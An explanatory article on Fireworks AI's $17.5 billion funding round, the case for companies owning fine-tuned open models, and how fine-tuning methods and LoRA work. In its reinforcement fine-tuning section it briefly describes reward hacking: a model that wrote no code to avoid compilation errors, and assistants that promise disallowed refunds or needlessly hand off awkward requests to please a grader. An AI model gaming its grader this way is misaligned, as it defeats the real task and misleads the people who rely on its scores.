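# Fireworks AI's $17.5 billion valuation and the bet that companies will own their AI models

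## What did Fireworks raise, and what is it betting on?

Fireworks AI is a private company in San Mateo, California, that adapts and runs artificial intelligence models for other businesses. It works with open models, which their makers publish for others to download and change. It sells tools to train those models further on a customer's own data, and computing power to run the result. Its customers include Uber, the e-commerce firm Shopify and the telehealth company Doximity. On July 16, 2026, it announced that it had raised about $1.5 billion from investors at a valuation of $17.5 billion, more than four times its valuation the previous October.

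Fireworks's valuation rests on its bet that companies will build their own specialized models, using knowledge that no AI laboratory has. Until now, businesses have usually rented AI, paying one of a few large laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, each time they use a general model that the laboratory does not release.

### The terms of the round

In *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026), Fireworks AI reported raising exactly $1.505 billion. Atreides Management, Index Ventures and TCV led the round. Nvidia, an investor since at least 2024, invested again, as did Lightspeed Venture Partners and Evantic Capital. Other backers include venture firms such as Bessemer and Menlo, as well as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

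Orrick, the company's law firm, gave the $17.5 billion valuation as a post-money figure in *Fireworks AI Closes Over $1.5 Billion in Series D Funding* (2026), which means that it includes the new money. Investors therefore valued Fireworks at just under $16 billion before they put in their $1.505 billion, which bought them about 8.6% of the company.

That last figure assumes that every share sold was new. Investors in a round sometimes buy part of their shares from existing holders, such as founders and employees, and that money doesn't go to the company. Fireworks AI (2025) disclosed that its October 2025 round "includes primary and secondary funding", meaning that investors bought both new and existing shares. Neither Fireworks nor Orrick gave a breakdown when announcing the 2026 round. If every share was new, the earlier owners gave up 8.6% of the company and Fireworks received the full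 $1.505 billion. If a fifth of the money instead went to existing shares at the same price, the buyers would still hold 8.6%, but Fireworks would have received about $1.2 billion, and the implied value before the round would be nearer $16.3 billion.

Fireworks plans to spend the money on engineers and on computing capacity around the world, and to deepen its partnerships with Microsoft and Nvidia. Lin Qiao, its chief executive, told CNBC that she wanted to go from 200 employees to 600 by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Fireworks raised $1.5bn on a bet that companies will build AI* (2026). Muppidi, in *AI Cloud Startup Fireworks Discusses $4 Billion Valuation Deal With Lightspeed, Index*, described Fireworks as one of a new class of cloud providers that rent out servers with Nvidia chips. Some of the new computing budget will therefore probably end up with Nvidia, which helped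 fund it.

Fireworks' valuation rose during the funding talks. In late May, Bloomberg's *Fireworks AI In Talks for Funding at $15 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported a figure $2.5 billion below the final $17.5 billion.

### The company and its earlier rounds

Seven people founded Fireworks in 2022: Lin Qiao, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, Dmytro Ivchenko, James Reed, Pawel Garbacki, Benny Chen and Chenyu Zhao. News reports usually describe them as former Meta engineers, though Zhao came from Google, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 noted in *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026). Qiao studied computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then worked at IBM, LinkedIn and Meta. At Meta, according to Index Ventures' *Candid with Index* (2026), she led the team behind PyTorch, the free software framework that researchers use to build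 and train a large share of today's AI models. Fireworks still presents itself to customers as the PyTorch team's company.

Its valuation has climbed steeply over three rounds.

| Date | Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Series B | $52 million | $552 million | Sequoia Capital |
| October 2025 | Series C | $250 million | $4 billion | Lightspeed, Index Ventures, Evantic |
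| July 2026 | Series D | $1.505 billion | $17.5 billion | Atreides, Index Ventures, TCV |

Sources give two figures for the 2024 valuation. AlgeriaTech and Value The Markets' *Fireworks AI Eyes $15 Billion Valuation in New Funding Round* both give $552 million, while SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $52M led by Sequoia at $522M valuation* (2024) gives $522 million. Using the higher figure, the valuation grew about sevenfold to $4 billion in the fifteen months to October 2025, then 4.4-fold to $17.5 billion in less than nine months. The last two valuations look comparable, since the $4 billion that Muppidi reported from the 2025 talks also included the new investment. Fireworks had raised $327 million by October 2025, so more than four-fifths of its total funding came in the latest round. By October 2026 it was in early talks about another round, at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

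Fireworks has changed how it describes itself more than what it sells. In 2024 the company advertised speed and low cost, and Qiao contrasted its smaller, privately deployable models with "proprietary mega models", which she called generic and hard to customize. In 2025 it called itself "the AI inference cloud", where inference means running a trained model to produce answers. By July 2026 it called itself "the platform for specialized intelligence", using "specialized intelligence" to mean models that a customer has adapted to its own data. But Fireworks already offered fine-tuning in 2024, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and its hosting business has continued throughout.

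Fireworks offers more than 200 models for text and images. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Fireworks closes $1.5B round at $17.5B valuation* (2026) describes how developers customize and run them. They state the task, upload training examples and can leave the technical settings to an automated assistant. They then run the finished model either on a shared service, where Fireworks manages the infrastructure, or on a dedicated cluster of chips, which performs better and allows more adjustment. They pay by usage. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026) names Together AI and Baseten as competitors. The large cloud companies sell similar services. Fireworks says its annualized revenue has passed $1 billion and that it processes more than 40 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day.

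### What renting and owning mean in practice

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about orders and returns. It begins by renting a model from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models. When a shopper types a question, the retailer's software sends it to the lab with instructions, the relevant passage of the returns policy and the shopper's order record. The lab's model turns all this into tokens and produces a reply, and the lab charges for both the input and output tokens.

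A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the maker's service or a partner's. The retailer can rewrite its instructions to the model or supply better documents, which often helps a lot, but it cannot change the weights or keep a copy of them.

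Later the retailer decides to own its assistant. It picks an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter under the terms of its licence. It gathers archived conversations in which its best staff settled a complaint well, and fine-tunes the model on them to produce a specialized model. Some of what the retailer used to spell out with every question, such as its tone or how it handles a late parcel, is now stored in the weights. Facts that change from one shopper to the next still have to be included with the question.

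Companies that own their models in this sense own the altered weights but seldom the machines that run them. Most retailers don't have their own AI chips, so this one pays an inference cloud such as Fireworks to run its model. It rents the computing capacity rather than the model, and in principle it can move its weights to another host.

A lab can also fine-tune its closed model for a customer, which is halfway between renting a model and owning one. OpenAI began offering this for GPT-4o in August 2024 and promised in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that customers' fine-tuned models would remain "entirely under your control". But while the retailer's examples would shape such a model, OpenAI would keep the weights, and the model would run only as long as OpenAI kept the underlying one in service.

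### The case for owning

Qiao describes two possible futures. In one, a handful of large laboratories own the AI and all other companies pay to use it. In the other, which Fireworks is working towards, every company builds its own, "shaped by the domain only it understands". In its blog post on the round, *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, the company writes, "Every company must own its intelligence".

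Qiao argues that a company's data, ways of working, customers and standards of quality exist nowhere else, so no general model can have learned them. Fireworks also argues that open models are fast approaching closed ones in ability, which makes them good enough to build on. By this reasoning, training an open model on a company's own material produces one that can match or beat general models at the tasks that matter to that company, faster and for less money. Quartz (2026) reported that Qiao told CNBC the cost was "five to 10 times cheaper" than that of a closed model of equal quality. Continued use of the product also supplies fresh data for the next round of training. Much of this argument depends on the claims about quality and cost. If either is wrong, a company may end up owning a model that is worse or more expensive than one it could have rented.

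Fireworks AI also warns companies about depending on another company's platform. When OpenAI told developers in May 2026 that it would close its fine-tuning service, Fireworks replied on X that building on a closed platform means renting your intelligence, and that "The landlord sets the terms."

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has made a related argument several times in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, he said that a firm that cannot embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (quoted in Gray, *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty in the Midst of an AI Gold Rush*). In a July essay, he argued that models learn from what he calls exhaust: the prompts people write, the tools AI agents use, and above all the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong. A company therefore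 pays for intelligence twice, "once with money, and again with something even more valuable" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East), which is the private knowledge it has to reveal to get good answers. He has also complained that the labs train freely on the open internet but restrict businesses from training on the labs' models (Fortune, 2026).

Nadella's remedy partly overlaps with Qiao's. He wants a "trust boundary" around a company's data, records of use, tests and adapted weights, so that these improve together under the company's control, but he also wants software that lets the company switch between AI providers. In a June essay, he wrote that the real opportunity lay in "building a learning loop on top of models" rather than in picking the best model, as The Decoder reported. In January, he had told an interviewer that firms could use several models, including open ones, or build smaller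 ones from the output of larger ones, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). A company could follow most of this advice and keep renting models, as long as it kept its own records and tests. Microsoft sells the cloud services in which companies would do this work, and it is a partner of Fireworks.

Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the same point in Marx's terms. He said in the summer of 2026 that customers want control over their computing, their models and their data, so that "they own the means of production". SiliconANGLE (2026) discussed the remark alongside a software package from Palantir and Nvidia that customers install on their own infrastructure. The companies had just extended it to run Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on networks cut off from the internet. In a letter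 to shareholders on August 3, Karp went further and accused the makers of large language models of intending, "knowingly or otherwise", to capture their partners' means of production, according to The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*. Karp's version of ownership is broader than Fireworks's because his customers would also control the machines.

### The case for renting

OpenAI came close to arguing the opposite when it announced the end of its fine-tuning service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, so fewer uses call for fine-tuning. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", the company wrote. OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, describes its models as "already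 pre-trained to perform across a broad range of subjects and tasks" and suggests that good prompting may be all a customer needs.

On this view, the customer's main gain is improvement that somebody else pays for. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its public retirement schedule, opens with the policy: "As we launch safer and more capable models, we regularly retire older models." OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A retailer that rents its model can switch its assistant to the newer one by changing a name in its software and checking that the answers are still good. It doesn't have to repeat any training, but it can't choose the retirement date, although OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models.

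The email is limited evidence of what the labs believe. It concerns the fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models, and a company that is closing a product has a motive to say that few people need it. In 2024, OpenAI called the same feature one of the most requested by developers. Its guide still lists benefits that fine-tuning adds to prompting, including shorter prompts, training on sensitive data without repeating it in every request, and making a small, cheap model excel at a single task. Customers can also still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, as Sawers points out.

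People outside the labs have made the rest of the argument, which is about upkeep. Pan (2026), in *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, compares a fine-tuned model to a fork, a programmer's word for a private copy of a shared program that drifts away from the original. When a better base model arrives, the owner can train again, which means paying for more training and testing and taking the risk of a new launch. It can stay on the old base and fall further behind the frontier. Or it can drop its own version and go back to prompting a general model, which Pan thinks is often the right answer, because base models can now do most of what companies used to buy fine-tuning for. He cites industry estimates that infrastructure and operations add 15–30% to direct training costs. He also worries that the provider will retire the base model, but that mainly concerns closed models, because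 nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded. The other costs apply to open models as well.

Owning a model also takes people who know how to train one. When Fireworks raised money in 2025, Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated that roughly 80% of enterprises could not yet do this kind of engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $250M at $4B valuation* (2025). Qiao answered that the skills would become more common. Fireworks now sells an automated training assistant meant to reduce the need for those skills.

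Breunig (2026), in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, disputes the assumption that general models keep getting better at everything. He argues that the big labs concentrate on a few uses and train their models to suit their own harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tools and instructions. A model trained this way may work less well inside anyone else's product. He acknowledges that defenders of the labs reply that strong coding and reasoning abilities will solve most other problems anyway.

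The labs can also address Nadella's complaint directly. Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released new models, lowered costs and added protections for business customers' intellectual property. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented these changes as an effort to retain those customers. If customers trust such protections, Nadella's complaint gives them less reason to leave.

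### The case for combining the two

Gavin Baker, who helped set the price of the round as chief investment officer of Atreides Management, said in the announcement, "We believe both frontier and open models will increasingly be used together." He called Fireworks well placed because companies would want specialized models alongside general ones. That is milder than Qiao's claim of two paths, since Baker does not expect companies to choose.

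Fireworks described its bet in two different ways on the same day. Its press release says companies "complement frontier closed models with open models" adapted to their own data, while its blog post says they are "no longer renting general intelligence."

If Baker is right, the retailer would use its own model for the thousands of routine questions about parcels and refunds, where its archive provides plenty of training data and the cost of each answer matters. It would rent a frontier model for the rare, complicated ones, such as a dispute involving a damaged import, two warranties and a customs charge. The retailer would need a way to tell the two kinds of question apart, and would have to revisit the boundary whenever either model improved. Nadella's switching layer would fit this arrangement well. On Baker's account, Fireworks can prosper while its customers keep paying OpenAI and Anthropic,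 so the labs could keep growing too. It is unclear how much of the work and spending would go to each side.

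## How does a company turn an open model into its own?

The retailer's assistant sorts each shopper's request into a category, such as late parcel, refund, faulty item or something a person must handle, and then drafts an answer. To move this work from a rented model to its own, the retailer has to choose an open-weight model, turn its archive into training examples and a test, train the model, and compare the result with the old assistant before shoppers depend on the new one. The training run is often the cheapest step. In *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, Couch (2026) estimates that one small run on 1,000 examples costs a few dollars, but expects dedicated specialists to need several weeks to produce the first usable version.

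### Prompting and retrieval come first

Before training a model, the retailer can improve its prompts, such as by adding a few example answers. It can also supply relevant facts with each question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the retailer's policies and product pages into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When a shopper asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt.

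Retrieval is well suited to facts because they are easy to update. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, somebody edits one document and the next answer can be right. A model fine-tuned on thousands of old conversations that mention "30 days" may keep repeating that figure until the retailer trains it again. Fine-tuning is better for consistent behavior, such as using the house tone or applying a sorting scheme with forty categories, which a model won't reliably learn from a document search. Long instructions can partly achieve this, but the retailer has to send them with every request. Retrieval can also lead to factual errors, because the model may still answer when the search misses the right passage.

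In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*, Lin Qiao matched each technique to the problem it fixes. The table adds what each technique needs, with quantities from Fireworks AI's current training page, *Specialized intelligence built on your data and taste*.

| Fault | Technique | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks facts, or the facts keep changing | Retrieval | Current documents to search |
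| Answers have the wrong format or behaviour | Supervised fine-tuning | Hundreds of good answers, or roughly 10 million tokens or more |
| Answers don't match the company's taste | Preference training | Hundreds to thousands of pairs of answers |
| The model is weak at the task itself | Reinforcement fine-tuning | A way to score answers, and often fewer than 100 prompts |
| The model is too slow or expensive | Distillation | A stronger model to learn from, and prompts |

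The two figures for supervised fine-tuning agree only if the examples are very long. A support exchange might be 500 tokens long, so 10 million tokens would be 20,000 exchanges.

Some companies stop at the first row. Hebbia, a Fireworks customer that analyses documents, got what it needed from prompting, retrieval and a good choice of model, according to Sacra's *Fine-tuning optional for document workflows*. An interviewee quoted in the piece called fine-tuning "a waste of compute". Each new open model improved Hebbia's results more than retraining would have. Couch found something similar in an informal test. Around the end of 2025, no model he tried with fewer than 35 billion weights could complete a simple coding task once in ten attempts. By September 2026, a model with 8 billion weights completed it eight times in ten, with no fine-tuning by him. The test covered only one coding task,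 but a company that had spent those months tuning a small model to do it would have gained little.

Couch accepts that fine-tuning can make sense for very high volumes of one kind of work, or for work that can wait. A large retailer's routine questions fit the first case. Even then, the fine-tuned model has to beat a well-prompted model with good retrieval, not just the existing assistant.

### Choosing a model and preparing the data

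The retailer wants the smallest model that can learn the job, because small models answer faster and need less hardware. A model with weights stored at 8 bits each needs about one gigabyte of memory per billion weights. Fireworks AI advises companies to measure a candidate's speed under a realistic load, read its licence, and look at benchmark results on similar tasks. These checks don't show how well a model will respond to training. Couch warns that a team finds that out only by training the model, so it may have to revisit its choice several times.

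The examples come from the retailer's archive, in which thousands of shoppers have asked where their parcel is and a handful have asked about a damaged import. Fireworks AI's *Turning Production Logs into Evaluation Datasets* argues that raw logs are too large, noisy and repetitive to use whole. Its method, which Plushcap summarizes under the same title, converts each query into an embedding and groups similar ones. The retailer's team can then take some requests from every group so that parcel questions don't dominate the examples.

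Someone must then decide which of the archived answers were good. Qiao thinks the people who run the product should do this, and that the quality of the answers matters more than the quantity. The archive also holds names, addresses and complaints. Couch points out that a company needs its customers' consent to train on such records and often lacks it. Even if customers consent, the model may memorize an exchange and repeat part of it to another shopper, so the retailer should remove personal details before training.

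Before training, the retailer sets aside part of this material as a test. The test requests should come from shoppers who aren't in the training data, preferably from later weeks, because near-copies of the training examples would inflate the model's score. The test also needs enough cases to detect the improvements the retailer cares about. In one Fireworks AI experiment with 300 test cases, two models scored within 0.33 percentage points of each other, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.33 to +5.00 points. With a test of that size, a retailer could easily mistake a three-point gain caused by chance for a real improvement.

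### Four ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to reproduce good answers. Each example pairs a request x with an approved answer made of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. At every position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

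L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the approved answer reads "Your refund will arrive within five days". If the model gives "five" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9, it would add only 0.11. The training software works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats this with the next batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Fireworks AI multiplies the amount each token adds to the sum by 0 for the request and by 1 for the answer, so the model learns to write answers rather than shoppers' requests.

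This loss compares wording, so it penalizes a good answer that uses different words from the approved one. The model also learns the staff's bad habits. If training repeats the same examples too often, the model overfits, meaning it memorizes them and does worse on new requests. In Fireworks's experiments, models gave valid answers to every training puzzle the company sampled, yet failed many new puzzles of the same kind. Training can also cause forgetting, where the model gets better at the task but loses general abilities, sometimes including its refusal of harmful requests. Couch gives the example of a model that classifies insurance claims. It also has to detect when two accounts of an accident conflict on timing, and nobody may have thought to train or test for that.

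Preference training uses comparisons. When a member of staff rewrites one of the assistant's drafts, the retailer gains a pair: the rewritten answer, y⁺, which staff preferred, and the draft, y⁻, which they rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It compares the model in training, p, with a frozen copy of the model it started from, p₀:

L = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

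The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first the two copies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss then falls to 0.63.

The formula uses only the difference in likelihood between the two answers. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. The model can also learn unintended patterns from the pairs. If staff nearly always lengthened the drafts they rewrote, it may learn to be long-winded.

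In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so the training needs no approved answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a programmable grader, which can be a set of rules, a test the answer must pass, or another language model working from a marking scheme. For the retailer, the grader might check whether the assistant chose the right category and quoted the right refund, then use a second model to score the tone.

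Suppose the model drafts eight answers to one request, and the grader scores two of them 1 and the other six 0, for an average of 0.25. In the common version of the method, the training software subtracts that average from each score, so the two good drafts get +0.75 and the six bad ones get −0.25. The software then makes every token in the good drafts somewhat more likely and every token in the bad ones somewhat less likely, and the model drafts again. If all eight drafts fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that request, so the starting model must succeed at least sometimes. Thinking Machines, an AI lab, used this version of the method in the experiments below.

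The model gets better at whatever the grader measures, which may not be what the company wants. Qiao described a model that her team trained to write code with as few compilation errors as possible. It avoided errors by writing no code at all. If the grader rewards polite answers that please the shopper, a support assistant may promise refunds that the policy doesn't allow. If the grader penalizes mistakes heavily, the assistant may pass every awkward request to a person. The score alone won't reveal these problems, so the retailer has to read samples of high-scoring answers during training.

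Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a small one, the student. In its simplest form, the teacher answers thousands of requests, and supervised fine-tuning trains the student on those answers. A more informative form uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible words. If the teacher gives "refund" 60% and "replacement" 30%, the student learns that both were reasonable, which it would not learn from "refund" alone. In either form, the student inherits the teacher's mistakes, and a very small student may lack the capacity to match the teacher.

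Requests invented by a model can also cause trouble. Couch notes that many models write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne when he asks for a story. A thousand invented complaints would have similar repeated patterns, and a student trained on them might handle invented complaints better than real ones. The retailer avoids this by having the teacher answer real requests. It also needs a teacher whose maker allows its answers to be used to train another model, and Nadella complained that the big labs restrict this.

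A company can use these methods in sequence. The retailer might start with supervised fine-tuning to fix categories and tone, then use reinforcement fine-tuning for the cases the assistant still gets wrong.

### How a LoRA adapter works

With any of the four methods, the retailer can train all the model's weights or only a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to train only added weights.

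A model contains many large matrices of weights. Each one, W, turns a list of input numbers x into a list of outputs, Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, and the change ΔW has as many entries as W itself. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that makes 16,777,216 numbers to learn. The researchers who introduced LoRA in 2021 suspected that one task needs a much simpler change, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, recount. They left W alone and built the change from two thin matrices:

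W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here r is the adapter's rank, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and α is a constant that scales the result. At rank 16, each thin matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% of the original matrix's 16.8 million. A condenses the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the adapter can change the output in only 16 independent directions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

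LoRA needs much less memory for training because the software must keep several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts far fewer weights. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more. The finished adapter for an 8-billion-weight model may be only tens of megabytes. The retailer can add BA to W permanently, which keeps the model at its original size and speed, or store the adapter separately so that several adapters can share one copy of the base model.

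### When an adapter is as good as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate each time. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the examples held more information than the adapter could store. Baseten (2025), a competitor of Fireworks, found the same pattern when training models to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even at 30,000 examples, while those of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

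Reinforcement fine-tuning works with even smaller adapters. On mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that adapters of rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The company attributes this to how little information a graded attempt carries, perhaps a single bit for right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each would supply about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million weights. The bit count is a rough argument, but it is consistent with the experiments.

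Many of the apparent differences between methods come from the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses its full fine-tuning rate will underestimate LoRA. Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants proposed as improvements. With a suitable learning rate for each, the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of one another. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier LoRA papers they checked had tuned the rate at all.

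Fireworks AI compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, using three artificial tasks that software could mark. In one, the model had to run short programs and report every step. Full fine-tuning led by 31 points, but the lead disappeared once Fireworks tuned the learning rates. In another, the model arranged components on a chip. Ten times more varied data roughly doubled LoRA's share of valid answers, while quadrupling the rank changed it by one point. Rank mattered more in the third task, assigning processor registers, where raising it from 32 to 128 added eight points.

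Full fine-tuning kept an advantage when one model had to learn all three tasks on the training budget for one task. It beat the best adapter by 4.29 points and used 8.6% more training compute, though Fireworks ran that comparison only once. The retailer's assistant also has several jobs to learn, so this result may be more relevant to it than the others. Fireworks warns that its exact numbers may not carry over to real work.

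The sorting half of the job might not need a model that writes text. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, published in October 2026, compares encoders, which read a text and assign a label, with decoders, which write text, at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. It reports that a fully fine-tuned encoder beat a decoder with a LoRA adapter by 6.61 points. On the encoder, full fine-tuning also beat LoRA at learning rates the researchers had fixed in advance. Part of that gap came from the choice of rates, since LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than it did at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 lower. A retailer could reasonably try LoRA first for the answers and a small, fully fine-tuned classifier for the sorting.

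### From the test to live traffic

The retailer now runs the old assistant and the new model on the requests it set aside, and compares their quality, speed and cost. How well each one sorts requests is easy to mark. For written answers, the retailer can have staff or another language model pick the better of two unlabelled answers. Fireworks AI has published a similar method that ranks models on logged conversations without approved answers, and reported that its rankings correlated strongly with an established test of airline customer service. A judging model also makes errors, so staff should check a sample of its verdicts.

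A high score on the company's own test is weaker evidence than it looks. Couch says he finds it fairly easy to make a small model excel at any given benchmark. When he sees a tiny model beat the best general ones on a chart, he concludes the test is poor. The retailer can check what its model has lost by adding requests its examples never covered and some general tests of reasoning.

Quality can also drop between training and release, even though the weights stay the same. Qiao explained that training software and serving software may do the same arithmetic in different ways and get slightly different results. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal parts. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* notes that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different parts. Fireworks says it matches the arithmetic in training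 and serving, and measures the remaining difference for every model it offers for training. The retailer can check for a drop itself by repeating its test on the version of the model that shoppers will use.

Finally, the retailer sends a small, randomly chosen share of live requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. It now compares them on commercial measures, namely how many shoppers get an answer without needing a person, how many come back within a week, and how many refunds were mistakes. Suppose the assistant handles 20,000 requests a day and resolves 70% of them, and the retailer gives the new model 5%. It would need about 1,800 requests on the new model, or two days of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73%. A full week would be safer, because weekend shoppers may ask different things. If the results hold, the retailer raises the share in steps and keeps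 the old assistant ready in case it has to switch back. It then uses the trial conversations in the next round of training.

### What Fireworks offers now

Fireworks has changed its training products considerably in 2026. In April, Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* announced three levels of help with training. The Training Agent, an automated assistant, chose a model, tried different settings, wrote tests and deployed the result. Managed Training let engineers submit a formatted dataset and pick a method, while Fireworks ran the job. The Training API was for teams that wanted to write their own training program. In July, Fireworks AI's *Choose a Training Path* still recommended managed jobs for standard work.

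Fireworks then paused managed reinforcement fine-tuning, according to a notice dated October 1, 2026, in Fireworks AI's *Changelog* (2026). Releasebot's *Fireworks AI Release Notes* (2026), which tracks software announcements, first logged the entry on September 19, so customers probably had about two weeks' warning. Fireworks gave no reason. It directed customers to the Training API, which can train all of a model's weights and handle up to 524,000 tokens of text at a time, compared with 32,000 in the managed version. Customers could still run seventy older models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several versions of DeepSeek and Llama, but could no longer fine-tune them on Fireworks.

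The October notice said that managed supervised training (SFT) and preference training (DPO) would continue. Fireworks still listed Managed Training as an option for one DeepSeek model on November 2, but by November 28 it was telling customers that managed SFT and DPO no longer accepted new jobs either. It didn't say when or why it had made the change. Customers could still deploy models they had already trained.

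Fireworks's training page now offers three options:

- Fireworks Lab sends the company's researchers to work with a customer's experts, and promises a finished model in six to ten weeks.
- Training Skills are ready-made recipes and instructions that a customer's own coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, can use to set up and run the training.
- The Training API leaves the training program in the customer's hands and runs the heavy computation on Fireworks's chips.

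In a reinforcement run through the API, the retailer's program picks the requests and has Fireworks generate draft answers with the current model. The program scores the drafts with its own grader and sends them back to Fireworks, which updates the weights. Fireworks AI explains that customers can train only LoRA adapters on the shared service, which charges by the token. They must rent dedicated chips by the hour to train every weight.

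These changes shift work to the customer. A managed job needed no training code, but the API needs a program that someone at the retailer understands well enough to fix, even if a coding agent writes most of it. The skills shortage that Gartner's analyst described in 2025 is therefore a bigger obstacle, unless coding agents can make up for it or the customer pays for the Lab.

When OpenAI announced in May that it would wind down its fine-tuning service, Fireworks presented this as a danger of closed platforms. Fireworks's own customers have since had to adapt to a similar decision, when it dropped seventy models, but they have more options than OpenAI's customers. They can download their adapters and the open models they are built on, and train them elsewhere. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced a managed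 service in March for a dozen open-weight models, including six of those that Fireworks dropped.

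## Why might an owned model cost less to run than a rented one?

After training its assistant, the retailer pays to run it every time a shopper writes. Lin Qiao's claim that Fireworks is "five to 10 times cheaper" than a closed model of equal quality is about this running cost. Qiao named no models or task in the remark, which Quartz took from CNBC, so whether it is true depends on which two models are compared. At late-2026 prices, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about an eighth as much on Fireworks as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol for the same support requests, which fits the claim if Flash can do the job as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger open model, costs slightly more than Sol.

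An owned model can be cheaper mainly because it can be smaller. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. If 8 billion weights are enough to sort and answer shoppers' requests, the retailer needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic of a general model that uses 800 billion weights per token. Competition also helps lower the price, because many companies can host the same open-weight model, while only the maker and its partners sell a closed one. Those hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training the original model.

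### How a model answers a request

A host's cost per answer depends largely on how many requests one chip can handle at once. Suppose the retailer's assistant is a Llama model with 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, running on a single Nvidia H100. A typical request is 3,000 tokens long, made up of 2,000 tokens of standing instructions and 1,000 tokens of policy passages, order details and the shopper's message. The answer is 300 tokens long.

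The chip first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. It has all 3,000 tokens from the start, so it can process them together, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In the second stage, decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a single token, the chip has to fetch all 8 gigabytes of weights from its memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. This is a large part of why hosts usually charge three to five times as much for output as for input.

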